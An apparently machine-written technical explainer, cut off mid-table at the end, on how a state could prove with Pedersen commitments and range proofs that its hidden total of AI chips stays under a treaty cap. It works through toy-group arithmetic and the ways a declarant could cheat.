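# Proving that a hidden total of AI chips stays under a cap, with homomorphic commitments and range proofs

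## The cap problem and the cryptography it needs

A cap on AI chips limits how many specialised processors for training and running large AI models a state or company may hold. Homomorphic commitments and range proofs are cryptographic tools that would let the holder show it obeys the cap without revealing how many chips it has at any one site or in total. The holder publishes a sealed number for each facility, anyone can add the sealed numbers, and a short proof then shows that the hidden total does not exceed the cap. Much of the method comes from work on digital currencies that conceal payment amounts.

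Most proposals for an international agreement on AI involve tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and two include a cap on chip production. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, most existing chips would come under control through declarations that the parties make when they join. The reporting threshold can be very low. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have national authorities legally require reports of any cluster larger than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips). Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

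A rival reading such a declaration wants good grounds for believing that the total is under the cap. The party that makes the declaration, the *declarant*, would rather provide those grounds without handing over an inventory of its computing capacity.

### What the rival should learn

Suppose a declarant has five facilities, and the agreed cap K is 1,000,000 chips.

| Facility | Chips |
|---|---|
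| 1 | 120,000 |
| 2 | 85,000 |
| 3 | 240,000 |
| 4 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 310,000 |
| Total, S | 815,000 |
| Headroom, K − S | 185,000 |

The headroom is the cap minus the total, so it is negative exactly when the total exceeds the cap. *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data centre directory, describes a working site of this size in Nebraska, with about 199,000 H100-equivalents. This unit measures computing power, so the number of physical chips there will differ.

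The rival should learn only whether S is at most K. It should not learn any of the five counts, the 815,000, or the 185,000. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system for a very similar problem, in which a trading program proves that a client's order is within its limit without revealing the amount. The program on the other side learns only that the order is within the limit, and receives a sealed value that the claim is tied to.

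The rival still learns from the five sealed numbers that the declarant has declared five facilities. Each answer also reveals something about the total, and several answers reveal more than one. If the declarant proved that its total was at most 820,000 and then admitted that it was above 810,000, the rival would know the total to within 10,000 chips. The parties are therefore better off fixing the cap once than letting the rival keep asking about new ones.

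EU law already protects information similar to chip counts for commercial reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power demand to report that figure and other indicators. As adopted, it makes public only totals for each member state and for the Union, and it treats the figures for an individual data centre as confidential because they affect the operator's commercial interests. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology trade association, had asked for safeguards of this kind, though it is not a neutral judge of what its members need to keep confidential. The regulation does not cover chip counts, but installed power is a fair proxy for them.

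The military case for secrecy is weaker. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider declarations about who owns computing hardware less sensitive than declarations about what it is doing. They acknowledge that an adversary could in theory use ownership data to pick targets, but point out that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. Still, they note that confidentiality-preserving technology could protect ownership declarations too, if the parties want it.

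A rival can also estimate chip counts from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group counts a site's cooling units, infers how much electricity its computing equipment needs, and divides by the power that each chip and its share of the server draw. By the group's own analysis, its estimates of power demand are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It usually guesses the type of chip from who owns the site and when it opened. As of December 3, 2026, the group estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a wide margin of error. Sealing the count for a big, conspicuous site therefore keeps a rival from turning a rough figure into an exact one. It protects more at small sites, or at ones with no visible cooling equipment.

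The European scheme can easily publish a total without its parts because operators send their figures to an authority that adds them up. Rival states may have no authority that both would trust with their numbers, so cryptography takes its place. Inspectors still have to check that the declared counts are true, because the cryptography can't show that.

### A group small enough to check by hand

The sealed numbers belong to a mathematical structure with its own arithmetic. Arithmetic modulo 23 keeps only the remainder after division by 23, much as a clock does with 12. So 8 × 4 is 32, which leaves 9. Because 23 is prime, every number from 1 to 22 has an *inverse*, a number that multiplies with it to leave 1. The inverse of 4 is 6, since 4 × 6 is 24, which leaves 1.

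Start from 1 and keep doubling modulo 23:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^x modulo 23 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

One more doubling turns 12 into 24, which leaves a remainder of 1, and the cycle starts again. These eleven numbers form a *group*. The product of any two of them is again one of the eleven, multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and each number's inverse is also in the set. The number of elements is the group's *order*, usually written q. Here q is 11, which is prime. A prime order is convenient because every element other than 1 generates the whole group. For example, the powers of 3 run through the same eleven numbers in a different sequence.

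Cryptographers usually write the group operation as addition. G stands for a fixed starting element, and xG stands for x copies of G combined. In the toy group, G is 2 and the operation is multiplication modulo 23, so 3G means 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. "Adding" 7G and 6G means multiplying 13 by 18, which gives 234, or 4 modulo 23. "Subtracting" an element means multiplying by its inverse.

The multipliers in that sum, the numbers in front of G, add up to 7 + 6 = 13, but the answer, 4, is 2G. Multiples of G repeat every eleven steps, so 13G and 2G are the same element. Multipliers are therefore added modulo 11, even though the elements themselves are computed modulo 23.

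Computing xG from x is quick even when x has 77 digits, because repeated doubling takes only a few hundred steps. Recovering x from xG is the *discrete logarithm problem*. In the toy group, the table shows that 13 is 2^7, so the discrete logarithm of 13 is 7. In a well-chosen group with q near 2^256, the best methods known for ordinary computers take about 2^128 steps, which is too many to be feasible. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, so confidence in the problem's difficulty rests on decades of failed attempts to find one.

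In practice the group is nearly always an elliptic curve. Its elements are points, which are pairs of numbers modulo a large prime that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 7 (x and y are coordinates here, unrelated to chips), plus one extra point that serves as zero. The line through two different points meets the curve at a third point, and reflecting that third point across the horizontal axis gives their sum. Modulo a prime, the curve is really a scatter of dots, but the same algebra works. Bitcoin uses the curve with the equation above, called secp256k1. Curves are attractive because they need smaller numbers. With multiplication modulo a prime, there are shortcuts for computing discrete logarithms, so the prime must be about 3,000 bits long, while a curve gives similar security with about 256 bits.

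### Commitments

A *commitment* is a published value that fixes a secret number without revealing it. The committer can later *open* the commitment by releasing the number and whatever else a reader needs to check it. A commitment must be *hiding*, so that nobody can work out the number from the published value, and *binding*, so that the committer cannot open it to a different number.

Dryja's MIT lecture slides, *confidential transactions* (2018), use a hash function to show why the two properties are separate. A hash function turns any input into a short scrambled string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string. Someone who publishes the hash of 5 therefore cannot later claim that the number was 6. But anyone can discover the number by hashing 1, 2, 3 and so on until the strings match. A chip count would be just as easy to discover, because a laptop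 can hash every number up to a million in about a second. The remedy is to hash the count together with a long random number, called the *blinding factor*, and to reveal both at the opening.

A commitment cannot be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If it hides the number perfectly, the published value must be consistent with every possible number, so openings to other numbers exist and the committer is bound only because it cannot find them. Designers have to choose whether hiding or binding will depend on a computation being hard.

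Blinded hashes have a different defect for the cap problem, because they cannot be added to get a sealed total. Combining the hash for a site of 120,000 chips with the hash for a site of 85,000 gives nothing useful. The declarant needs an *additively homomorphic* commitment, in which combining two sealed values gives a sealed value of their sum.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true while giving nothing else away. Gopalakrishna gives the standard definition, which has three parts:

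- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, no cheating prover gets the verifier to accept, except with negligible probability.
- *Zero knowledge*: anyone could produce a convincing imitation of what the verifier sees without having the secret, so what the verifier sees cannot contain it.

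A small example helps explain the last of these. Schnorr's identification protocol proves that the prover knows the discrete logarithm of a public element. In the toy group, suppose the public element is Y = 9 and the prover's secret is a = 5, since 5G = 9. The prover picks a random number w, say 8, and sends T = wG = 3. The verifier replies with a random challenge e, say 4. The prover answers with z = w + ea, which is 8 + 20 = 28, or 6 modulo 11. The verifier then checks that zG equals T + eY. The left side is 2^6, which reduces to 18. The right side is 3 × 9^4, which is also 18 because 9^4 reduces to 6.

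An honest prover always passes because zG equals wG + eaG. For soundness, suppose a prover could answer two different challenges after sending the same T. In the example, the answer to challenge 4 was 6, and the answer to challenge 1 would have been 8 + 5 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. Dividing the difference between the answers by the difference between the challenges gives the secret. Here that is (6 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 4/3, and since the inverse of 3 modulo 11 is 4, the result is 4 × 4 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. Anyone who can answer two challenges can therefore work out the secret, so a prover who doesn't know it can prepare for at most one. Its chance of passing is at most 1 in 11 with eleven possible challenges, and a negligible 1 in 2^256 with 2^256 of them.

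As for zero knowledge, the verifier could have written the whole exchange alone. Choose z = 6 and e = 4 first, then compute T as zG − eY. That is 18 times the inverse of 6, or 18 × 4 = 72, which leaves 3. The forged record is the same as the real one, and nobody needed the number 5 to make it. What convinced the verifier was the order of events: T came before the challenge. (The argument assumes that the verifier really does pick the challenge at random.)

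The verifier must learn nothing about the hidden data "beyond what the claim itself reveals" (*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, 2026). In the example of the five facilities, the claim reveals that S is at most 1,000,000. Some proofs are sound only against provers with limited computing power, and strict writers call those *arguments*. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) uses "zero-knowledge proof" for both kinds, as is common.

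A forgeable record is unsuitable for a public declaration, because an onlooker cannot know that the challenge came after T. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* replaces the verifier's challenge with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. The prover can no longer choose e first and work back to T, since changing T changes e unpredictably. It can publish T and z once, and anyone can recompute the hash and check the proof years later. The security argument treats the hash function as if its outputs were truly random. It also requires the hash to cover the whole statement, as Gopalakrishna stresses. If the hash covered T but left out Y, a cheat could fix T, e and z first and then solve for a Y that passes the check, without knowing that Y's discrete logarithm. For a chip declaration, the hash should cover every commitment, the cap, the date and the names of the parties, so that nobody can reuse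 an old proof for a new claim. The toy group offers no security here, because a cheat could try one T after another until the hash gave the challenge it had prepared for.

### The protocol in four lines

1. **Commit.** For each facility i, the declarant publishes Vᵢ = xᵢG + rᵢH, a Pedersen commitment to the chip count xᵢ, where rᵢ is the blinding factor and H is a second public element.
2. **Add.** Anyone adds the five commitments and gets a commitment to the total S.
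3. **Subtract from the cap.** Anyone computes D = KG − (V₁ + ... + V₅), which is a commitment to the headroom K − S.
4. **Prove not negative.** The declarant publishes a *range proof*, a zero-knowledge proof that the number inside D lies between 0 and 2^n − 1.

With n = 20, the range runs from 0 to 1,048,575, which covers any headroom under a cap of a million. The declarant in the example knows that D holds 185,000, so it can make the proof. If it had declared 1,015,000 chips, D would hold −15,000, and the declarant could not make the proof because that value is outside the range.

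Confidential cryptocurrency transactions use the same approach. According to Mysten Labs' *Zero-Knowledge Range Proofs* (2023), the sender of a hidden payment has to prove that the amount going in, minus the sum of the amounts coming out, is not negative. In the chip version, a public cap replaces the hidden amount going in.

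## Pedersen commitments and how they add

The protocol seals each count x as V = xG + rH, where r is a random number. The first term fixes x, and because multiples of G add up, anyone could total the xG values from different sites. But xG alone would not hide x, because a rival could compute G, 2G, 3G and so on up to a million and look for a match, just as it could with an unblinded hash. Adding rH prevents that search. *Speranza* (2023), a paper on software signing, likens this second term to a one-time pad, a cipher that hides a message by combining it with a random key of equal length.

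Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, used such a commitment to split a secret among several people so that each could check their share. Pedersen presented the paper at CRYPTO 1991 and credited a draft by Bos, Chaum and Purdy with a very similar scheme, which differed only in its method for choosing G and H.

In the toy group, let G be 2 as before and let H be 3. The powers of 3 modulo 23 are:

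| r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3^r modulo 23 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 8 |

Three very small facilities hold 3, 2 and 1 chips. The declarant draws the blinding factors 4, 7 and 5 and multiplies:

| Facility | Count x | Blinding factor r | 2^x | 3^r | Commitment V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 96, or 4 |
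| 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 26, or 3 |

The declarant publishes the commitments 4, 8 and 3. If it later has to show an inspector the count at facility 2, it releases the opening (2, 7). The inspector computes 4 × 2 = 8, which matches the published commitment, and the other two counts stay hidden. On Bitcoin's curve, a commitment takes 33 bytes however large the count is.

### Why the count stays hidden

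Consider the 4 that the declarant published for facility 1. Every possible count has a blinding factor that gives 4:

| Count x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r that gives V = 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The same is true in any group of prime order q. For any commitment V and any candidate count x, exactly one r between 0 and q − 1 satisfies rH = V − xG, because the multiples of H run through the whole group. If the declarant draws r uniformly at random, each count therefore produces a given V with the same probability, 1/q. A rival who thought a site was twice as likely to hold 120,000 chips as 85,000 will still think so after seeing the commitment. Cryptographers call the scheme *perfectly hiding* because even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the rival.

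The proof requires r to be uniform over the full range and fresh for every commitment. If the declarant used the same r for a site in two successive reports, subtracting one commitment from the other would cancel the blinding and leave (x′ − x)G. The rival could then find the exact change in the count by trying every plausible value. If r were drawn from only a million possibilities, the rival could find the count itself by listing xG for a million counts and V − rH for the million blinding factors, then looking for an element on both lists.

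### Why the declarant cannot change it

Suppose a declarant finds two openings of one commitment, (x, r) and (x′, r′), with different counts. Then:

xG + rH = x′G + r′H

(x − x′)G = (r′ − r)H

The two blinding factors must differ. If they were equal, the right side would be zero copies of H, and x and x′ would have to be equal too. Because q is prime, the declarant can divide by r′ − r:

H = [(x − x′)/(r′ − r)]G

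The number in brackets is the discrete logarithm of H to base G. In the toy group, the commitment 4 opens as both (3, 4) and (6, 5). The formula gives (3 − 6)/(5 − 4) = −3, which is 8 modulo 11. This is correct because 2^8 is 3 in the toy group.

Anyone who can open a commitment in two ways can therefore compute that logarithm. Binding is *computational*, meaning that it holds only as long as nobody can compute the logarithm, and a large quantum computer would break it.

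In *Automated Cryptographic Analysis of the Pedersen Commitment Scheme*, Metere and Dong (2017) checked the proofs of both properties by machine, using the proof-checking framework EasyCrypt. The proofs are therefore very unlikely to be wrong. The remaining risk is that the declarant already knows the logarithm of H, which the scheme assumes they don't.

### A declarant that knows the logarithm

Write h for the logarithm, so that H = hG. In the toy group h is 8. Someone who knows this can open a commitment to (x, r) as (x + 8t, r − t) for any t at all. The extra 8t copies of G cancel the t missing copies of H:

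(x + 8t)G + (r − t)H = xG + rH + t(8G − H) = V

With t = 1, the opening (3, 4) becomes (11, 3). Since 11 is 0 modulo 11, the facility with three chips can now claim to have none, and the check passes because 1 × 3^3 = 27, which is 4 modulo 23. To reach a particular count x′, the cheat sets t = (x′ − x)/h. At full scale, a declarant with 1,015,000 chips could open its total as 815,000. It could also produce a valid range proof, because the proof requires only an opening with a number in the right range.

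This mistake turned up in an internet voting system that Scytl supplied to Swiss Post. Its servers shuffled encrypted votes and published proofs that they had altered none, and the proofs relied on a version of Pedersen's commitment with several base elements. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, found that the code made each of these elements by raising a generator to a random exponent. Anyone who knew the exponents could open a commitment to different values, so binding depended on the software erasing them from memory.

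Lewis and colleagues built a transcript that passed verification even though votes had been changed. To do this, an attacker needed to know the randomness behind those votes, for instance from a hacked voting device. They concluded that no change to the audit could detect the manipulation afterwards, so the fix had to be made when the system generated the elements. Scytl had a formal security proof, but it assumed the shuffle was sound. Lewis and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone had planted the flaw, though they pointed out that a deliberate flaw would ideally look like an accident.

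Swiss Post then acquired full rights to the system in 2020, rewrote key algorithms and began publishing them, according to its *Disclosure of e-voting system*. Outsiders have continued to examine the system, and one report on the Swiss Federal Chancellery's website covers work from June to December 2025.

### Choosing H so that nobody knows

The usual remedy is to compute H from a public text with a hash function. Suppose the hash of an agreed sentence, reduced modulo 23, comes out as 7. That isn't one of the eleven elements, but squaring any number from 1 to 22 gives one that is. Here 7 × 7 is 49, or 3, so H is 3. No exponent appeared anywhere in the calculation. (In a group of eleven, of course, anyone can look up the 8.)

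The shortcut of hashing the text to an exponent and multiplying G by it is insecure, because anyone who repeats the calculation learns the logarithm of H. If the hash were 8, for example, H would be 8G, which is again 3. *Hashing to Curves* (Faz Hernandez, 2026) puts this method first in a list of insecure ones.

*Hashing to Elliptic Curves* (Faz-Hernandez, Scott and colleagues) specifies a safe procedure for hashing text to a point on an elliptic curve. It hashes the text to two numbers modulo the curve's prime, maps each number to a point on the curve, and adds the points. It uses two numbers because one would miss part of the curve and favour some points over others. If the curve has more points than the prime-order group in use, a final multiplication moves the result into the group. The procedure hashes the text together with a tag unique to the application, so that unrelated systems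 don't share hash outputs.

An older method tries one x-coordinate after another until one gives a point on the curve. Faz-Hernandez and colleagues advise against it because its running time can leak a secret input, as happened with Wi-Fi passwords. The text used to generate H is public, so the leak wouldn't matter here, but rival states have little reason to depart from a published specification.

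Gregory Maxwell's *Confidential Transactions*, the design for hiding Bitcoin amounts, hashes G to get H. Besides being simple, this prevents whoever proposes G from computing H first and then offering a known multiple of it as G, which would be possible if H came from some unrelated text.

So before accepting any commitments, each state should recompute H from the agreed text. It should also confirm that G is the curve's published generator and that both elements belong to the group of order q. Pedersen's membership test combines q copies of an element and checks that the result is the identity. In the toy example, 3^11 is 1, whereas 7^11 is 22, so 7 fails. Neither G nor H may be the identity. If H were, rH would vanish and anyone could find a count by trying possible values. The states also need to check that their software uses these values, since the Swiss flaw was in the code.

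The commitments bind the declarant only if it doesn't know h, so the rival must be sure of that. They hide the declarant's values for any H other than the identity, even if the rival knows h. In a two-country agreement, the rival could therefore pick H and keep h secret. A third country couldn't rely on the result, though, because the rival might have given h to the declarant. Pedersen suggested having a trusted centre choose H, or having the participants choose it jointly through a coin-flipping protocol. Hashing seems better for states because outsiders can check it too.

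### Hashes and ElGamal as alternatives

A blinded hash avoids G and H and works well enough for a single count, but it is unsuitable for the cap problem because hashes of separate counts can't be added to get a hash of their total. Its hiding also depends on the hash function scrambling its input thoroughly, which is a stronger requirement than making it hard to find two inputs with the same output. The online textbook chapter *Commitment Schemes* points out that a function could meet the weaker requirement and still leak the first bit of its input.

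ElGamal commitments do add. An ElGamal commitment is the pair (rG, xG + rH), which is a Pedersen commitment with rG attached. For facility 1 the pair is (16, 4), since 4G is 16. Only r = 4 gives the first element, and with r fixed, only x = 3 gives the second. This makes binding unconditional, so even a declarant that knew h couldn't open the commitment to a different value.

In exchange, secrecy is weaker. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can recover r from rG and then find the count. Anyone who knows h can also find the count, because h copies of rG make rH, and subtracting rH from the second element leaves xG. In the example, 16^8 is 12, and dividing 4 by 12 gives 8, which is 3G. This is ElGamal encryption with h as the decryption key. *On the Use of Pedersen Commitments for Confidential Payments* (Alimi, 2021) explains that the key holder still has to find x by trying every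 value. This is easy to do for chip counts.

| Scheme | Published value | Hiding | Binding | Adds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | hash(x) | None for small numbers | Computational | No |
| Blinded hash | hash(x, r) | Computational | Computational | No |
| Multiple of G | xG | None for small numbers | Perfect | Yes |
| Pedersen | xG + rH | Perfect | Computational | Yes |
| ElGamal | (rG, xG + rH) | Computational | Perfect | Yes |

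The choice between Pedersen and ElGamal commitments depends on which failure would be worse. *Introduction to Switch Commitments*, from Grin, a cryptocurrency that conceals transaction amounts, argues for Pedersen. Binding only has to be unbreakable when someone makes a commitment, but hiding has to last, since an attacker can store today's records and unseal them decades later. The same argument applies to chip declarations, which a rival will surely keep on file. The argument for ElGamal is that a declarant that secretly broke Pedersen's binding could exceed the cap without anyone noticing, whereas breaking ElGamal's hiding would compromise only the declarant's privacy.

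Grin computes each blinding factor partly from a hash of an ElGamal commitment. The result works as an ordinary Pedersen commitment today, but if binding ever looks doubtful, the network can start requiring users to reveal the ElGamal part as well. This restores binding but gives up perfect hiding.

### Adding and scaling sealed counts

Additivity follows from regrouping the terms. For two facilities:

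V₁ + V₂ = (x₁G + r₁H) + (x₂G + r₂H) = (x₁ + x₂)G + (r₁ + r₂)H

The sum of the commitments is itself a commitment to the sum of the counts, and its blinding factor is the sum of the individual blinding factors. For m facilities, the result is SG + RH, where S is the total count and R is the sum of the blinding factors modulo q. The addition can be done without knowing any of the counts.

In the toy group, the product of the commitments is 4 × 8 × 3 = 96, which is 4 modulo 23. The counts add up to 6, and the blinding factors add up to 16, which is 5 modulo 11. A fresh commitment to 6 with blinding factor 5 is 2^6 × 3^5, or 18 × 13 = 234 after reducing each factor modulo 23, and 234 is also 4 modulo 23. Facility 1 has the same commitment as the total by coincidence, and such repeats are hard to avoid in a group of only eleven elements.

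A declarant willing to reveal its total could stop here and release the opening (6, 5). Anyone could check it against the published commitments, and they would learn nothing about how the chips are spread among the sites except that they total six. A declarant that also wants to keep the total secret needs the range proof.

Multiplying a committed count by a public constant takes almost no computation, because multiplying c copies of V together gives a commitment to cx with blinding factor cr. Doubling facility 1's count gives 4 × 4 = 16, which opens as (6, 8), since 18 × 6 = 108, which is 16 modulo 23. This would be useful if a treaty capped computing power rather than the number of chips. Suppose one type of chip counts as 2.5 H100s. If the cap is in tenths of an H100, anyone can multiply the committed count of those chips by 25 and the committed count of H100s by 10 before adding them.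 The declarant would need a separate commitment for each type of chip at each site.

Pedersen also described an efficient way to prove that two commitments hold the same number, which would let a declarant show that a site's chip count hasn't changed since its last report. Say facility 1 still has three chips and the declarant reseals the count with blinding factor 9. The new commitment is 8 × 18 = 144, which reduces to 6. Dividing 6 by the old commitment, 4, gives 13, which is 5H. The declarant releases the 5, which is the difference between the two blinding factors. Anyone can then check that the commitments differ only in their blinding factors, and the 5 reveals nothing about the count. Pedersen did not see an efficient way to prove that two commitments hold *different* numbers.

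Although commitments can be added, nobody can tell from them alone which of two hidden numbers is larger or whether a hidden total exceeds the cap. There is also no known way to combine commitments to two secret numbers into a commitment to their product. If a chip's performance were also secret, for instance, outsiders could not derive a commitment to a site's total computing power from the commitments to its chip count and per-chip performance. The declarant would have to publish that commitment along with a zero-knowledge proof that it had multiplied correctly.

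## The headroom commitment and the problem of negative numbers

The facilities' commitments add up to SG + RH, which seals the total S. The cap K is public and needs no blinding factor, so anyone can compute KG and subtract the sealed total from it:

D = KG − (V₁ + ... + Vₘ) = KG − SG − RH = (K − S)G − RH

The result, D, is the *headroom commitment*, an ordinary Pedersen commitment to K − S with blinding factor −R. The declarant knows this factor because it chose every rᵢ.

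In the toy group, the commitments 4, 8 and 3 combine to 4. With a cap of 8, KG is 2^8, or 3, and the inverse of 4 is 6, so D is 3 × 6 = 18. The three facilities hold six chips, which leaves a headroom of 2, and the blinding factor of D is −5, or 6 modulo 11. A fresh commitment to 2 with blinding factor 6 is 2^2 × 3^6 = 4 × 16 = 64, or 18 modulo 23, the same value as D.

The rival should compute the headroom commitment D itself. If the declarant supplied D, it could seal an unrelated number such as 5 and truthfully prove that 5 is not negative. The verifier in Gopalakrishna's trading system likewise computes for itself the sealed gap between the order and the limit.

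The published scheme closest to the chip protocol is for Bitcoin exchanges, which hold customers' coins much as banks hold deposits. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) shows how an exchange can prove that its assets cover its debts to customers without revealing either amount. An exchange with a surplus makes a fresh commitment to the surplus and attaches a range proof. It must also prove that assets minus debts minus surplus is zero, since otherwise the fresh commitment could hold any number in the range. A chip declarant can skip this extra step by making the range proof about D directly.

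### A shortage that looks like a surplus

D alone doesn't show whether the declarant obeys the cap, because the same calculation works for any total. If the cap were 5, the declarant's six chips would be one too many. KG would be 2^5, or 9, and D would be 9 × 6 = 54, or 8. D would then commit to a headroom of −1. But multipliers in the toy group wrap around at 11, so −1 and 10 are the same multiplier, and the declarant could open D to show ten chips to spare. In a group of order q, an excess of one chip appears as a headroom of q − 1.

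A different commitment scheme would not prevent wraparound. Shehata, Han and Thyagarajan (2025) prove in *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* that every additively homomorphic commitment over a finite group wraps around. Because the group is finite, repeatedly combining a commitment to 1 with itself must eventually return to the starting point. ElGamal commitments have the same problem.

Shehata and colleagues also describe how a cheat could exploit it. Their dealer has to prove that one committed number is the remainder when another is divided. The obvious method is to commit to the quotient too, so that everyone can use the commitments to check that the remainder plus the divisor times the quotient equals the original number. Dividing 5 by 3 leaves 2, but a dealer in a group of order 11 could claim a remainder of 1 and a quotient of 5. The check passes because 1 + 3 × 5 is 16, which is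 5 modulo 11.

"Not negative" therefore has no meaning in the group until the parties define it. They do this by requiring the headroom to fall in a range that starts at 0 and is tiny compared with q. A k-bit range runs from 0 to 2^k − 1. With a cap of a million chips, a 20-bit range holds every valid headroom. If the total exceeds the cap, whether by one chip or ten million, the headroom lands just below q, far outside the range.

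Supply chains raise the same difficulty. Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, considers a rule that a processor's declared outputs may not exceed its inputs. Adding and subtracting the commitments gives a commitment to inputs minus outputs, but the rule is an inequality, so a range proof has to show that this difference is not negative.

### Why each facility needs its own range proof

A range proof on D still leaves a large hole. Suppose that the fifth facility in the earlier example really holds 610,000 chips, which puts the declarant 115,000 over the cap. It publishes five truthful commitments and adds a sixth for a site that has no chips at all:

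| Facility | Real count | Committed number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 2 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 3 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| 4 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 610,000 | 610,000 |
| 6 | 0 | −300,000 |
| Total | 1,115,000 | 815,000 |

The committed headroom is 185,000, the same as for the honest declarant. The range proof on D passes, and the sixth commitment looks like any other.

The declarant could tell a simpler lie by committing to 310,000 chips at facility 5, but an inspector could catch it by counting the chips there and asking for the opening. With a negative sixth entry, every facility that has chips matches its commitment exactly. To detect the lie, inspectors would have to ask for the opening at the empty site, and a declarant with a hundred sites could reasonably hope that a few random checks would miss that site.

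The remedy is to require a range proof for every count. Modulo q, −300,000 is q − 300,000, so a declarant that must prove each count lies between 0 and 2^20 − 1 cannot include it. A range proof on the sealed total alone would not exclude it, because the total of 815,000 is itself within that range.

An insolvent exchange could use the same trick by inventing customers with negative balances to shrink its apparent debts. Dagher and colleagues therefore require a range proof for each customer's balance. Maxwell notes that in hidden payments, a spender could turn two coins into outputs of −5 and 7 and throw the −5 away. The newer solvency scheme in *Xiezhi* (Deng and Clark, 2026) still checks both that no balance is negative and that assets minus debts are at least zero.

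Once every entry has its own range proof, an invented entry can only raise the total. The declarant can still understate the count at a real facility or omit the facility entirely, and detecting either requires evidence from outside the cryptography.

The extra proofs need not take up much space. In *Bulletproofs*, Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2018) put the range proofs in the original *Provisions* design at more than 13 gigabytes for an exchange with two million customers. They calculated that their method could combine these into one proof of less than 2 kilobytes, though the commitments, one per customer, would still take up 62 megabytes.

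### The full claim

The declarant has to prove that it knows counts x₁ to xₘ and blinding factors r₁ to rₘ for which three things hold:

- Vᵢ = xᵢG + rᵢH for every facility i.
- Every xᵢ lies between 0 and 2^n − 1.
- The headroom K − (x₁ + ... + xₘ), reduced modulo q, lies between 0 and 2^k − 1.

The proof must show that the declarant knows an opening of D with a small headroom, because such an opening exists even when the declarant is over the cap. Take the declarant that was one chip over a cap of 5, for which D was 8. It can open D as (10, 6), but 8 is also facility 2's commitment, which opens as (2, 7). Pedersen commitments hide perfectly, so every possible D has an opening with a small headroom, and proving only that one exists would be worthless. Binding protects the rival, because in a large group the declarant cannot find that second opening.

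The proof must still rule out wraparound in the sum. Let S be the ordinary sum of the committed counts, not reduced modulo q, and let d be the headroom the declarant has proved is in range. The commitments guarantee only that d and K − S agree modulo q, where K is the cap, so S + d − K must be a multiple of q. If that multiple is zero, S = K − d and the declarant obeys the cap. If it is negative, S is even lower.

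The danger is a positive multiple, which requires S + d − K to be at least q. The largest value that S can take is m(2^n − 1), and the largest value of d is 2^k − 1. Cheating is therefore impossible if

q > m(2^n − 1) − K + 2^k − 1

For the toy group with two-bit ranges, three facilities and a cap of 8, the right side is 9 − 8 + 3 = 4. Since q is 11, the condition holds.

If the cap is lowered to 5 and the headroom is allowed three bits, the right side becomes 9 − 5 + 7 = 11, and the condition narrowly fails. Three facilities with three chips each hold nine chips, four over the cap. Their headroom is −4, which is 7 modulo 11. That is the largest number that fits in three bits, so the cheat passes the range check.

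The headroom range must also be wide enough for every honest declarant. With a cap of 8 and k = 2, a declarant can prove headrooms only up to 3. One with four chips is under the cap but has a headroom of 4, so it could not make the proof. To cover every honest total down to zero, 2^k − 1 must be at least K, which means k = 4 here. The toy group is too small for that, because the right side of the condition becomes 9 − 8 + 15 = 16, and a declarant with nine chips could pass off its headroom of −1 as 10.

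Groups used in practice are large enough to meet both requirements. Gopalakrishna's faster proof engine uses the ristretto255 group, whose order is slightly more than 2^252, or about 7 × 10^75. For the five facilities under a cap of a million, with 20 bits for each count and for the headroom, the right side is 5,291,450. Even with 64-bit ranges, wraparound would become possible only with around 2^188 facilities.

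Solvency schemes use the same kind of bound. Dagher and colleagues allow 51 bits per balance in a group with q near 2^256, so their sums are safe for fewer than 2^205 accounts. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) limits each balance to the size of its number system divided by the number of entries.

If the cap applies to computing power, the sum of the weights replaces m in the condition, because a count that the verifier multiplies by 25 can contribute up to 25(2^n − 1) to the total. K must then be in the same units as the weighted counts.

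The bit length n must be large enough for the chip count of the largest facility. If the declarant obeys the cap, no site holds more than K chips, so the 20 bits that suffice for the headroom also suffice for every count.

### What the rival learns

A declarant has three ways to show that its committed total is acceptable:

| Method | What the declarant publishes | What the rival learns about the total |
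|---|---|---|
| Open the sum | S and R | Its exact value |
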